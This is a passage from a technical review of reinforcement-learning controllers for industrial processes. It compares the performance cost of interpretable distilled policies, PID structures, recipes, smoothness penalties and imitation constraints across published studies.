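| Neural policy (teacher) | – | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |

The value-weighted expert model costs €0.37 more than the neural policy. That is 12% of the neural policy's €3.01 margin over no control and 29% of its €1.26 margin over the price rule. The 29% is the relevant figure for a farm that already uses the price rule. For the whole farm, €0.37 comes to about €13,000 a day, or €4.8 million a year if the six test months were typical. On the same assumption, the expert model would still save about €11.5 million a year compared with the price rule.

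### The price of form and the price of justification

The table shows two sources of the loss. Moving from the neural policy to the full additive model raises the cost from €0.21 to €0.36. This €0.15, or 5% of the margin over no control, is due to the additive form. Moving from the full model to the expert model raises the cost by another €0.27, or 9% of the margin. The expert model keeps only terms that an expert can justify to the grid operator and the farm's owners, and it has seven terms instead of fifteen. The study doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Value weighting then reduces the cost by €0.05.

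An engineer who asks only for a readable form would therefore lose much less performance than one who also asks for a reason behind every term. Whether the extra requirement is worthwhile depends partly on why a term looks wrong. Some terms are wrong, such as the curve for past over-delivery that the researchers replaced, but others may only look wrong. The researchers expected the farm to cut output more as the price estimate became more negative. The learned curve instead cuts output especially hard between −€150 and −€200, and less on either side. They found that an estimate in this band is more likely to end in a negative settlement price. They suggest that other market participants cut output only at still lower prices, so in this band they have not yet reacted and the price has not yet recovered. An expert who removed the dip because it looked unfamiliar would have removed something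 useful.

Value weighting changes only the fitting step. It gives each row of the table a weight, so that the student copies the teacher most closely where the teacher's actions earn most. The payment makes a poor weight, because some quarter-hours go badly under every policy. For example, if the day-ahead forecast was too high and the price is positive, the farm can do little except produce all it can. Bruninx and colleagues therefore based the weight on how much more the policy earned than the price rule would have in the same quarter-hour. They capped extreme values, scaled the rest to between −1 and 1, and took an exponential so that every weight was positive.

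The weighted expert model has an 8% lower cost than the unweighted one, although both have the same R² (0.57) and the same average error. Copying accuracy therefore does not reflect the improvement. It also understates the full model's performance, since that model reproduces only 61% of the variation in the teacher's actions but keeps 95% of the teacher's margin over no control. Even an unreadable model with many more parts, fitted for comparison, reproduced only 72%. Much of what the students fail to copy apparently adds little to performance.

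The cost table gives one average per policy and no spread across training runs, so a gap of €0.05 could easily be luck. The gap between the price rule (€1.47) and the full additive model (€0.36) is much harder to explain that way. The averages also don't show how the policies performed in bad quarter-hours. In the worst 5% of quarter-hours, costs exceeded €16.24 for the weighted expert model, almost the same as for the price rule (€16.30), and €15.56 for the full additive model. The expert model's advantage over the price rule therefore comes mainly from ordinary and good quarter-hours.

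### Trees on a power grid and in a data centre

Trees have produced much less consistent results elsewhere. The next table compares three cases. A higher reward is better in each, and *r* uses the rule-based or passive controller in the second column as the fallback.

| Task | Fallback reward | Tree's reward | Teacher's reward | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 1,821.5 | 5,584.0 | 4,529.9 | 1.39 |
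| Cooling towers | 360.2 | 370.2 | 397.4 | 0.27 |
| Server cabinets | 1,697.1 | 1,695.1 | 1,721.8 | −0.08 |

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) fits a decision tree with 100 leaves to imitate a teacher controller on a simulated grid with 14 substations. The teacher has 219 possible actions and relieves overloaded lines by changing which lines and generators connect to which part of a substation. The training data include only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. In 100 test episodes of up to three weeks each, the tree kept the grid running to the end in 59, the teacher in 37, and a controller that did nothing in three.

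A student policy can beat its teacher only if the teacher is some way from optimal. Dmitruka and Freivalds think their teacher was only partly trained. After 200,000 steps it still spread probability over several actions and sampled from them, so it sometimes took a poor one. The tree always takes the same action in the same state, so distillation in effect removed part of the teacher's randomness. The study did not test the teacher always taking its most probable action, which would show how much of the tree's lead comes from removing randomness alone. The tree also used all 100 of its leaves on stressed states, where the choice of action matters most.

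The task may also have been easier than one would expect from the number of actions. Two actions dominated the teacher's choices in stressed states, and a single leaf of the tree, which reconfigures one substation, covers 89.6% of the recorded samples. A simple policy loses little performance when the best behaviour is nearly simple too. In one test episode, though, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator tolerates short overloads, but a grid operator might not, and the overload isn't visible in the average reward.

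Copying accuracy was again a poor guide to reward. Dmitruka and Freivalds also distilled the teacher into a forest of 100 larger trees that vote on the action. The forest matched the teacher's most probable action in 63.3% of states, against 78.3% for the single tree, yet the two earned nearly the same reward (5,581 and 5,584). The forest had 190,628 nodes (comparisons and leaves together) against the tree's 199, which made it unreadable without increasing its reward.

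The two cooling results point the other way. In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) built a simulator from a detailed model of the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One neural policy adjusts the water temperature at the cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors. Another sets the coolant's temperature and flow in each server cabinet and divides the flow among groups of servers. Naug and colleagues distilled both policies into trees. The tower tree earned 93% of the reward of its neural policy, and the cabinet trees earned 98%. The paper concludes that the trees match the neural policies, which seems fair if one compares only these rewards.

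However, a controller that follows an industry guideline also earned 91% and 99% of the teachers' rewards. The tower tree keeps about a quarter of the teacher's margin over that controller, and the cabinet trees keep none. A percentage of the teacher's reward is hard to interpret alone because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every score would push all these percentages closer to 100 without changing the plant or *r*. The values of *r* are rough because the trees and the guideline controller appear in separate sets of results, possibly from different simulated days. The teachers' rewards differ by up to about seven points between the sets, which is small compared with the tower margin of 37 but not with the cabinet margin of 25.

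The students' training method also mattered a great deal. Naug and colleagues weighted each recorded state by how strongly the teacher preferred its chosen action to its least likely one. Without the weights, the cabinet trees' reward fell from 1,695 to 1,537, far below the guideline controller's. For the towers, the unweighted tree had a slightly smaller average error than the weighted one (0.115 °C against 0.122 °C) but a lower reward.

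### When a tree stops being simple

The tower tree has 848 leaves and a depth of 17. The cabinet policy needs two trees, one with 830 leaves and a depth of 17 and the other with 1,993 leaves and a depth of 28. (The paper swaps the leaf and node counts of the smaller tree.) An operator can trace a past decision through at most 17 comparisons in the tower tree. But recognizing a controller means anticipating its next move, and nobody can do that with 848 possible outcomes in mind. By this standard, the cooling trees gave up performance for simplicity but are still too complex to recognize.

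Operators can still learn something from part of a large tree. The upper levels of the tower tree compare the wet-bulb temperature (the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool water in the current weather) with the temperature of the water leaving the tower. Cooling engineers use this difference to judge how hard a tower is working, so they would recognize the logic. Individual fans' power use appears only at deeper levels. An operator who learned the top five or six levels might predict the general direction of most moves but not their size, though nobody has tested this.

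The power grid tree is in between. Its depth is 18, but most of its decisions end in the same large leaf, so its usual behaviour can be described in one sentence. Depth and leaf counts describe the whole tree, but operators mostly see the parts used in daily operation.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) distills a neural policy into decision trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 comparisons. The policy chooses among five power levels for a simulated heat pump, based on the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest temperature the occupants accept. The study compares full trees, which extend every branch to the same depth, with uneven trees, which repeatedly extend only the leaf whose actions differ most from the neural policy's until they reach the permitted number of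 comparisons. Over 14 test days, the uneven trees approached the neural policy's daily reward with fewer comparisons than the full trees. This suggests that placing comparisons well can avoid part of the performance loss from using a small tree. The study presents its rewards only as box plots and has no rule-based controller, so it doesn't show what share of the neural policy's advantage over such a controller the trees keep.

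Pruning instead starts with a large tree, which the engineer cuts back. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* first distilled neural policies for ten standard test tasks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. On easy tasks the trees nearly matched the neural policies, scoring 488 against 500 at balancing a pole on a cart and 355 against 355 at controlling a simulated swimmer. On harder tasks with several continuous motors, they lost about half the score. They scored 5,023 against 8,898 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, and 1,815 against 3,917 on a two-legged walker. These losses occurred before any pruning, when the trees were still far too large to read.

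In a spacecraft landing task, the tree scored 233 and its teacher scored 149. The study suggests that the teacher had overfitted to its training and that the coarser tree generalized better to new episodes. This teacher, like the noisy grid teacher, was a poor baseline for judging the tree.

The most successful pruning method in the study counts how often the policy visits each part of the tree and removes the parts it visits least. It then runs the shorter tree and keeps the cut only if the reward stays above a minimum. Otherwise, it restores the parts and tries removing half as many. On a version of the landing task with continuous thrust, the reward fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 164 with 126, then rose to 206 with 32. These rewards had standard deviations between about 90 and 160, so the rise may be partly due to chance.

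In a plant, the rarely visited branches could include emergency responses. Rerunning the policy protects such a branch only if the emergency occurs during the simulated test. An engineer who prunes this way should add rare disturbances to the test or exempt the branches that handle them from pruning.

### Chattering

A small tree may be easy to read and still control the equipment badly. Imagine a tree for the distillation column that opens the steam valve to 60% when the liquid level in the base is above 50% and to 40% when it is below. If the column needs about 50% steam to hold its level, the valve has to alternate between the two positions, and noise in the level measurement makes it switch more often. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering, and it wears out valves and pumps. A proportional loop would respond to a small change in level with a small movement of the valve.

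Al-Tamari and Kadour compared a neural controller with a decision tree trained to imitate it. Each had to keep a pole upright on a simulated cart. The neural controller balanced the pole with small, gradual changes in force. The tree, which had a depth of 7, also kept the pole upright for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs, but it switched the direction of the force rapidly and the pole swung between two angles. (The paper reports a swing of about 0.5 radians each way, which can't be right, since a run fails beyond 0.21.) Both controllers earned the same perfect score because the reward was one point for each step with the pole upright.

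A controller with an *r* of 1 can therefore still be unacceptable to any maintenance department. A reward that penalizes valve movement would reveal the problem, and so would a separate count of how often the equipment reverses direction. Engineers should always make that count when they compare a tree with its teacher.

More leaves make each jump smaller but the tree harder to read. A gap between the threshold for switching up and the threshold for switching down prevents noise from triggering a switch, but adds one more number to remember. Each leaf can also hold a short linear formula instead of a constant. Jumps are less of a problem in additive models. The curves in the wind farm study consist of many small steps because the fitting method builds them from shallow trees, although the edges of the band between −€150 and −€200 are still abrupt.

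Plain neural policies can also chatter. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three training algorithms on a simulated industrial control problem. One produced a policy that swung between extremes, overshot and never settled, while another converged smoothly to the setpoint.

The price threshold rule is probably the most abrupt policy in the wind farm study, but it is also the one that people in the industry know best. When the price estimate passes −€186, the rule takes the farm from its schedule to its minimum output in one step. Operators can anticipate this sudden move if they know the threshold. Smoothness and simplicity help operators in different ways, so an engineer who wants both has to specify both.

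### PID structures

Another way to keep a learned policy simple is to start from a structure the plant already uses. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) treats a PID loop as a very small neural network. Its inputs are the loop's three error terms, and its three weights are the loop's tuning constants, or gains. Reinforcement learning can then adjust the gains directly, starting from the plant's existing ones. The policy is readable from the beginning, so it doesn't need distillation.

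Fixed gains suit a process that behaves similarly across its operating range, but many chemical reactors do not. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) use a neural network to set new gains at each step from recent measurements and setpoints. An ordinary PID calculation then uses these gains to compute the action. They tested the method on a simulated stirred reactor with two loops, one that adjusts the cooling temperature to control product concentration and one that adjusts the inflow to control volume. They compared it with a fixed-gain PID controller and a neural policy that sets the cooling temperature and inflow directly. The rewards below are negative because they penalize deviations from the setpoints, so values closer to zero are better.

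| Test | Fixed PID | Network that sets PID gains | Plain neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following setpoints, one outside the trained range | −1.77 | −1.33 | −2.08 |
| Unmeasured change in the feed | – | −1.38 | −1.76 |
| High product concentration | −6.81 | −4.04 | – |
| High product concentration, after wider training | – | −2.07 | – |

The plain neural policy did worse than fixed PID in the first test, so the optimization margin is negative and *r* has no useful meaning. Compared directly, the policy with the PID structure had a reward 0.75 closer to zero than the plain one. The two performed comparably in training, but a gap opened when the test included a concentration lower than any in the training runs. A PID calculation responds to the measured error even at a setpoint that was absent from training, while a plain network has to learn that response from examples, and it had none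 at that concentration.

Two things weaken the result. First, Bloor and colleagues trained both policies with the same search method, which tries out a small population of networks and moves them towards the best ones found so far. They chose it partly because their PID network was small (16 neurons per layer). The plain policy needed 128 neurons per layer, so another method might have suited it better. Second, they describe the advantage over fixed PID in normal operation as marginal and say that their tuning of the fixed controller may account for it.

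The familiar structure fails in the test at high concentration. Raising the cooling temperature yields more product at first, but beyond about 390 kelvin a second reaction consumes the product faster, and raising it further yields less. Both the fixed controller and the original network kept their gains large and positive, and the reactor became unstable. The network learned to reduce the gain near the peak only after Bloor and colleagues added this region to the training.

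An operator would recognize less of this controller than the name PID suggests. The calculation is familiar, but a neural network sets the gains. In the concentration loop they can range from −5 to 25, so the same error could produce a strong correction at one moment, a weak one later, and even a correction in the opposite direction. Displaying the current gains beside the trend charts would help. Narrowing their permitted range would also help, but might bring back some of the performance loss.

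### Recipes

A controller for a batch plant, which processes one load at a time, can change its settings less often. The recipe that Brandner and Lucia kept for their simulated polymer reactor has three phases and 14 adjustable numbers, such as how fast to increase the feed, which temperature to hold and how strongly the temperature loop should react. Their policy is a neural network, but it sets each number only once per batch, when the recipe reaches that step, and the recipe and its linear loops then run the reactor. The operator can read the settings at the start of a phase and know how the reactor will run until the phase ends, which isn't possible when a policy chooses the feed and cooling at every control step.

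Restricting the policy to 14 choices per batch improved the results. Over 50 test batches, the reactor finished on average more than an hour sooner than with a hand-tuned recipe, and it broke no limits. Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 plain neural policies to control the feed and cooling directly. Only 58 of them completed all 50 batches within the five hours allowed, and only two of those broke a limit in fewer than 5% of the recorded states. The best plain policy was slower than the hand-tuned recipe and broke a limit in 1.54% of states. The restricted policy probably did better because 14 choices per batch are much easier to learn than a continuous stream of them, and because even a badly trained restricted policy starts from a working recipe.

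The recipe still makes batches slower than they could be, although these plain policies are too weak to show it. Brandner and Lucia also ran a model predictive controller with an exact model of the reactor, and it finished batches faster than any of the learned policies. The time lost to the recipe is the difference between its batch time and that controller's, minus whatever time the controller would lose on a real reactor, where no model is exact.

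## What smoothness penalties cost

Neural policies, like small decision trees, can chatter, often for reasons that have little to do with the plant. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a very simple task. The controller sees how far a position is from its goal, and its action moves the position directly, without noise or delay. The best action equals the distance. The trained policies instead pushed almost fully one way or the other, overshot and oscillated. Mysore and colleagues suspect that once a policy learns to oscillate early in training, small improvements can't get it to stop. When they added a penalty for abrupt changes, the policy came close to the ideal.

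In that task, the penalty removed movement that did not improve performance. A real plant also needs some fast moves, and a penalty that suppresses them reduces the savings.

### Two kinds of smoothness

A policy is temporally smooth if it takes similar actions at successive steps, and spatially smooth if it takes similar actions in similar states. On a distillation column, temporal smoothness means that the steam valve doesn't jump from one minute to the next. Spatial smoothness means that the policy would choose nearly the same valve position if the liquid level in the base read 50.5% instead of 50%.

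The distinction between temporal and spatial smoothness matters because of measurement noise. Consider a policy that moves the valve by 4 points for each point of measured level. If the real level drifts by one point in ten minutes, the valve drifts by 4 points, which nobody would mind. If the sensor also flickers by half a point, the valve jumps by 2 points every time the policy acts. Ahn and colleagues show that the action changes no faster than the sum of two terms, one for the plant's real movement and one for the noise. Temporal smoothness limits the first term, and spatial smoothness limits the second. The noise term is zero in a simulator with perfect sensors, so tests there understate the benefit of spatial smoothness.

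The sensitivity in the example, 4 points of valve per point of level, corresponds to what mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. A policy π has the constant *K* if

‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ ≤ K ‖s₁ − s₂‖

for every pair of states. A small *K* makes the policy gentle everywhere, including in the few states where the plant needs a fast response. Much of the later research tries to avoid that side effect.

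### The CAPS objective

Mysore and colleagues called their method Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS). It subtracts two penalties from the ordinary training objective *J*:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

L_T is the distance between the actions in two successive states. L_S is the distance between the actions in the current state and in a randomly chosen nearby state s̄. The researchers set the width of that neighbourhood based on the measurement noise they expected.

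The weight λ_T penalizes changes in action from one step to the next, and λ_S penalizes different actions in similar states. If both are zero, training produces the unrestricted controller. If both are very large, training favors a policy that holds the same action whatever happens. The temporal penalty resembles move suppression in MPC, but it acts only during training, so the finished policy takes no longer to run.

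Engineers can filter a policy's output instead of changing the policy, but Mysore and colleagues found that filters behaved inconsistently when used with neural controllers. One likely reason is that a filter delays the action, and the policy never trained with that delay.

To measure the result, they break the recorded actions into frequencies and calculate

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) Σ Mᵢ fᵢ

where Mᵢ is the amplitude at frequency fᵢ, *n* is the number of frequencies and f_s is the sampling rate. Rapid back-and-forth movement raises this smoothness score more than slow drift of the same size, so a lower score means smoother control. Scores from different tasks are not necessarily comparable.

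The CAPS experiments covered four simulated tasks and four training algorithms, with 11 policies trained for each combination. CAPS improved the smoothness score in every combination, but its effect on reward varied. When the task was to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright, reward worsened by 13% to 29% with three of the four algorithms, because the smoother policies took longer to raise the pendulum. On a four-legged robot called Ant, average reward rose with all four algorithms, although it varied widely between policies.

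On a real quadrotor drone, policies trained with CAPS used almost 80% less power than an earlier neural controller, whose oscillations could overheat the motors. That controller was a poor baseline, so the result is weak evidence of how much power CAPS would save over a well-tuned one. But it shows that control fluctuations can waste energy, an effect that a simulator may leave out.

### Later versions of the penalty

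Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, argued that CAPS smooths too broadly. The random neighbouring states it uses for comparison can lie far from any state the plant would reach, and its temporal penalty links every action to the next, which pulls the whole policy towards one constant action. L2C2 (locally Lipschitz continuous constraint) instead draws comparison states from a box around the current state, and the size of the box depends on how far the plant moved in that step. The penalty is strongest close to the current state and weaker towards the edge of the box. The policy can therefore change gradually in some regions and abruptly in others.

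Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, changed the temporal penalty. Their method, Grad-CAPS, penalizes changes in the rate of movement instead of the movement itself. It also scales each change by the net distance that the action covers over two steps. If Δ_t is one move, Δ_{t+1} the next and δ their sum, the penalty is

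‖Δ_t − Δ_{t+1}‖ · tanh(1/‖δ‖)

with a tiny constant added to δ to avoid dividing by zero. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) keeps the scaling factor from exceeding 1.

The table applies four penalties to three invented valve movements, with positions in percent.

| Valve positions at successive steps | Size of moves (CAPS) | Squared moves | Changes between moves | Scaled changes (Grad-CAPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
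| Step: 40, 40, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Ramp: 40, 40, 42, 44, 46, 48, 50, 50 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Zigzag: 40, 40, 42, 40, 42, 40, 42, 42 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.8 |

The CAPS penalty is the same for all three. Squaring the moves, as Ahn and colleagues do, penalizes the step more but still gives the ramp and the zigzag the same penalty. Only the formula in the last column separates the zigzag from the two movements that an operator might make on purpose, and its result depends on the units. With positions written as fractions (0.40 instead of 40), the step and the zigzag receive the same penalty, so engineers should try the formula on a few such sequences before training with it.

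Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, take the temporal term from Grad-CAPS and replace the spatial term. Their method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state. For the column, these are the readings that noise and small disturbances could produce one minute after a given reading. An extra output of the network learns to predict the next action from the previous state, and the penalty pulls the actual action towards that prediction. The method therefore needs only states that the plant has visited, not invented ones.

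### What the penalties did to return

Kwak and Hwang compared the methods on six simulated tasks with two common training algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from experience with the current policy, while soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old experience and rewards some randomness in the actions. With PPO, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by 43.3% on average and had the highest return in three of the six tasks. With SAC, it lowered the score by 27.9%, and its return was similar.

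With PPO, every penalty reduced the return on the pendulum and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. On Hopper, the return fell 7% with ASAP, 6% with Grad-CAPS, and about 19% with each of CAPS and L2C2. Kwak and Hwang attribute ASAP's loss to too much spatial smoothing where the action has to change fast. As with the cooling rewards, these percentages are shares of the total return, not of the optimization margin, because Hopper's return includes one point for each of up to 1,000 steps on which the robot stays upright. If the fallback were a robot that only stood still, *r* would be about 0.89 for ASAP, 0.91 for Grad-CAPS, and 0.71 to 0.72 for the other two.

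Ahn and colleagues later repeated the Hopper test using the smoothing settings from the ASAP study and a tuned version of PPO. They trained ten policies for each method and tested each on ten held-out random seeds. They also tested their own gradually rising penalty, which covers only temporal smoothness.

| PPO on Hopper | ASAP study: return | ASAP study: smoothness score | Repeat: return | Repeat: smoothness score |
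|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,902 | 1.71 | 2,658 | 1.16 |
| CAPS | 2,362 | 0.28 | 2,440 | 0.47 |
| L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.34 | 2,704 | 1.50 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 | 0.19 | 3,309 | 0.58 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.18 | 2,780 | 0.44 |
| Rising temporal penalty | – | – | 3,002 | 0.22 |

In the repeat, only CAPS still reduced the return, while L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP increased it. The 95% interval for the unpenalized policy is about ±685 points, which is larger than any of the losses in the ASAP study. With this number of runs, a 7% loss on one task is indistinguishable from chance.

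The rising penalty lowered the score by 63.2% on average across five tasks and both algorithms. On Ant, Hopper and Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, it was the only method whose average return never fell below the unpenalized policy's. The comparison somewhat favours the rising penalty, because the researchers tuned it on these tasks but kept the earlier settings for CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP. They chose the smoothest setting whose average return stayed above the lower end of the unpenalized policy's interval. For PPO on Hopper, that rule would allow average return to fall by about a quarter.

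The timing of the penalty also mattered in their experiments. With SAC on Ant, the unpenalized policy earned a reward of 3,656. A constant penalty at full weight reduced this to 2,572, a loss of 30%, and a constant penalty at half weight reduced it to 3,129. A policy trained with a penalty that rose from zero to full weight, averaging half, earned 4,251 and was about as smooth as the half-weight policy (0.56 against 0.53). Smooth policies with high reward evidently existed, but training under a constant half-weight penalty didn't find them, so much of the apparent loss from smoothness was a training failure.

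The temporal penalty also makes actions in nearby states somewhat more similar, so dropping the spatial penalty may be less risky than it sounds for a plant with noisy sensors. If two states can both lead to the same next state, the temporal penalty pulls both of their actions towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between such actions can't exceed twice the temporal penalty. The effect weakens when nearby states share few possible next states. In two simpler tasks, the researchers strengthened it by adding noise to the next state, but this lowered the return.

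Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, explain why L2C2 hardly smooths policies. When a state has many measurements, a random point in the sampling box almost always lies close to an edge, where the penalty is weakest. The measure of difference between two policies also levels off when the difference is large, so training receives almost no signal in the worst cases. Finally, averaging the penalty over many states directs some of the training at states where the policy is already smooth.

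The penalty was tested with all three faults corrected, using 20 random seeds on three simulated robots and two algorithms, with sensor noise added after training. Policies trained with the corrected penalty were smoother than those trained without a penalty in all six combinations of robot and algorithm, and performed better in all but one, Hopper with one of the algorithms. The original penalty had almost no effect. A report that a smoothness penalty caused no loss of performance therefore means little unless it also shows that the policy became smoother.

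### When smoothing is free and when it costs

Lee and colleagues tested the two situations separately by having the controller track a square wave, which jumps between two values, and a cosine wave, which changes gradually. The reward is the negative of the tracking error, so a value closer to zero is better.

| Method | Square wave: reward | Square wave: average change in action | Cosine wave: reward | Cosine wave: average change in action |
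|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (SAC) | −14.3 | 0.15 | −16.6 | 0.29 |
| CAPS | −18.6 | 0.14 | −20.7 | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAPS | −14.3 | 0.14 | −14.2 | 0.17 |

On the cosine wave, the unpenalized policy zigzagged around a target that moved gradually. Grad-CAPS removed part of the zigzag and followed the wave more closely. CAPS removed more of the movement but tracked the wave worse. On the square wave, CAPS increased the error by 30% and barely changed the amount of movement. Tracking a square wave requires jumps, and CAPS penalizes a necessary jump as much as a useless zigzag of the same total size.

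Grad-CAPS tracked the waves about equally well at every penalty weight tested, from 0.05 to 3.0. CAPS tracked better at low weights but zigzagged more, and at high weights it no longer followed the waves properly. How much performance CAPS loses therefore depends heavily on how carefully the weight is chosen.

A penalty that keeps all of the return may also do less smoothing. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running animal, CAPS cut the average change in action by 39% and the return by 22%. Grad-CAPS lost no return but cut the change in action by only 10%. To account for this, Ahn and colleagues compared penalties at the same smoothness score on Hopper and Walker. At moderate smoothness, temporal and spatial penalties earned similar returns. As smoothing became stronger, the temporal penalty kept substantially more of the return than the spatial penalty did.

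Smoothing is likely to reduce performance on tasks that reward speed. Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested their corrected penalty at increasing weights on Ant, where the goal is to move as fast as possible. At higher weights the robot moved more smoothly but earned less reward, though it could still walk at every setting. They attribute the loss to the task, but the results on the same robot with a penalty that rises during training suggest that keeping the penalty constant may account for part of the loss.

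Noise makes smoothing more valuable. With SAC on Hopper, the policy trained with a rising penalty outscored the unpenalized one by 390 points without noise and by 732 at the highest noise level that Ahn and colleagues tested. At that level, the unpenalized policy had lost more than half of its noise-free return.

The gap can be wider still on hardware. The same researchers trained policies to hold a robot arm near a target. In simulation, the unpenalized policy stayed within 10 cm of the target in every test. On a real arm, it did so for 8% of 36 targets, compared with 50% with CAPS and 72% with the rising penalty. The best policy stayed within 5 cm for only 17% of targets. Kobayashi and Yamanaka saw a milder effect on a four-legged robot, with ten trials per policy. By the end of training, their smoothed policy followed speed commands about as accurately as the unpenalized one and did less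 mechanical work, though it had been less accurate partway through.

### Compressors in a factory

Most of these figures come from simulated robots, and many of the tasks reward fast movement. A distillation column's controller makes fast adjustments mostly in response to disturbances. Smoothing should therefore reduce a column's performance only slightly in normal operation and more when the feed suddenly changes, but robot benchmarks can't confirm either prediction.

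Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, studied a system closer to a process plant. Three 30-kilowatt compressors supply a tool factory with compressed air. Two can vary their speed, and the other is either on or off. The researchers built a simulator from about two weeks of factory records and trained a policy in it with the reward

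R = −(C_energy + P_pressure + P_switching)

C_energy is the cost of electricity. P_pressure grows as the pressure rises further above a reference value. P_switching applies only when the on-off compressor starts and stops more often in an hour than its manufacturer allows. Unlike CAPS, which penalizes every change, P_switching doesn't reduce performance as long as the best schedule stays within that limit.

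In a simulation of one representative day of recorded demand, the policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller because it kept the pressure lower on average. That saving is smaller than the error of the calibrated simulator in Darmstadt. The researchers also varied the weights of the pressure and switching terms. Moderate changes shifted the balance between energy, pressure and switching but did not change the general strategy. They give no energy figures for the different weights, so how much of the saving the switching limit removes can't be determined from this study.

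A penalty in the reward affects the policy less directly than one in the training objective. Mysore and colleagues point out that the reward reaches the policy only through a learned estimate of future rewards, which may be inaccurate. But a reward can penalize things that CAPS can't, such as the number of starts per hour, which matters to maintenance departments.

Like the wind farm's price rule, the compressor policy can change its output abruptly in a way operators recognize. Bezold and colleagues held the pressure fixed, raised the forecast demand and recorded the policy's output. The output rose smoothly with one variable-speed compressor but in jumps with three machines, because the policy started another compressor when demand passed a threshold. Operators schedule compressors the same way and would expect the jump. A penalty that delayed it would make the controller smoother but probably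 harder to follow.

### Choosing the weight

An engineer who wants to know what smoothing costs on a particular plant has to measure it at several weights:

1. Train several policies at each of five or six weights, including zero, with each weight about three times the one before. Raise the weight gradually during training, so that the result doesn't include the cost of a poor search.
2. Test every policy in the simulator with realistic sensor noise and the same disturbances, including a few sudden ones such as a trip of the feed pump. Report those separately, because an average over ordinary hours would hide the loss.
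3. Measure movement in units that matter to the plant, such as valve travel per hour, reversals and machine starts.
4. Plot the return against the movement, with an interval for the loss at each weight. Choose the highest weight at which the whole interval lies within a tolerance set in advance.
5. Put a price on wear and repeat the choice with that price included.

The cost of wear can outweigh the energy saving. If all three compressors in the factory ran at full power all day, a 4% saving would come to 86 kilowatt-hours a day, or about €17 a day at an assumed price of €0.20 per kilowatt-hour. A few extra repairs a year could cancel that saving.

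The figures below are invented and describe a steam valve on a column. Savings and added wear costs are measured relative to the fallback controller.

| Penalty weight | Valve travel (points per hour) | Steam saving ($ per day) | Saving lost, with 95% interval | Extra wear ($ per day) | Net gain ($ per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | – | 30 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 100 | 0 (−3 to 3) | 12 | 88 |
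| 0.3 | 60 | 97 | 3 (0 to 6) | 6 | 91 |
| 1 | 30 | 85 | 15 (11 to 19) | 3 | 82 |
| 3 | 15 | 60 | 40 (35 to 45) | 1 | 59 |

When only steam is counted, a tolerance of $5 a day leads to a weight of 0.1. When wear is also counted, weights of 0.1 and 0.3 are too close to tell apart, and both beat the unrestricted policy by about $20 a day. At a weight of 0.3, *r* is 0.97 for steam alone and 1.30 with wear included.

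That 1.30 is partly an artefact, because the unrestricted policy's training reward did not include the cost of wear. If the engineer knows that cost, it belongs in both controllers' rewards. The smoothness penalty is then worth adding only if it makes training easier, protects against noise that the simulator leaves out, or makes the controller easier to follow.

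## What staying close to operators' past actions costs

A smoothness penalty limits only how abruptly a policy moves. An imitation constraint also limits where the policy ends up, by keeping it close to what operators, or an existing controller, did in similar conditions.

Engineers usually keep a learned policy close to operators' past actions to prevent it from failing, rather than to keep it recognizable. They can't let a half-trained policy run a production plant while it learns, and a simulator leaves out some of the plant's behaviour, so *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* recommends training on plant records. A policy trained this way, by offline reinforcement learning, often fails unless something keeps it near the records. Few studies therefore have a working unconstrained policy to compare with, which makes it hard to measure how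 much performance the constraint loses.

### Four ways to keep a policy close

The simplest form adds a squared-error term. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed one line of an established algorithm called TD3. Like many such algorithms, TD3 learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. Their version, TD3+BC (BC stands for behaviour cloning), looks for the policy π that maximizes the average over the records of

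λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

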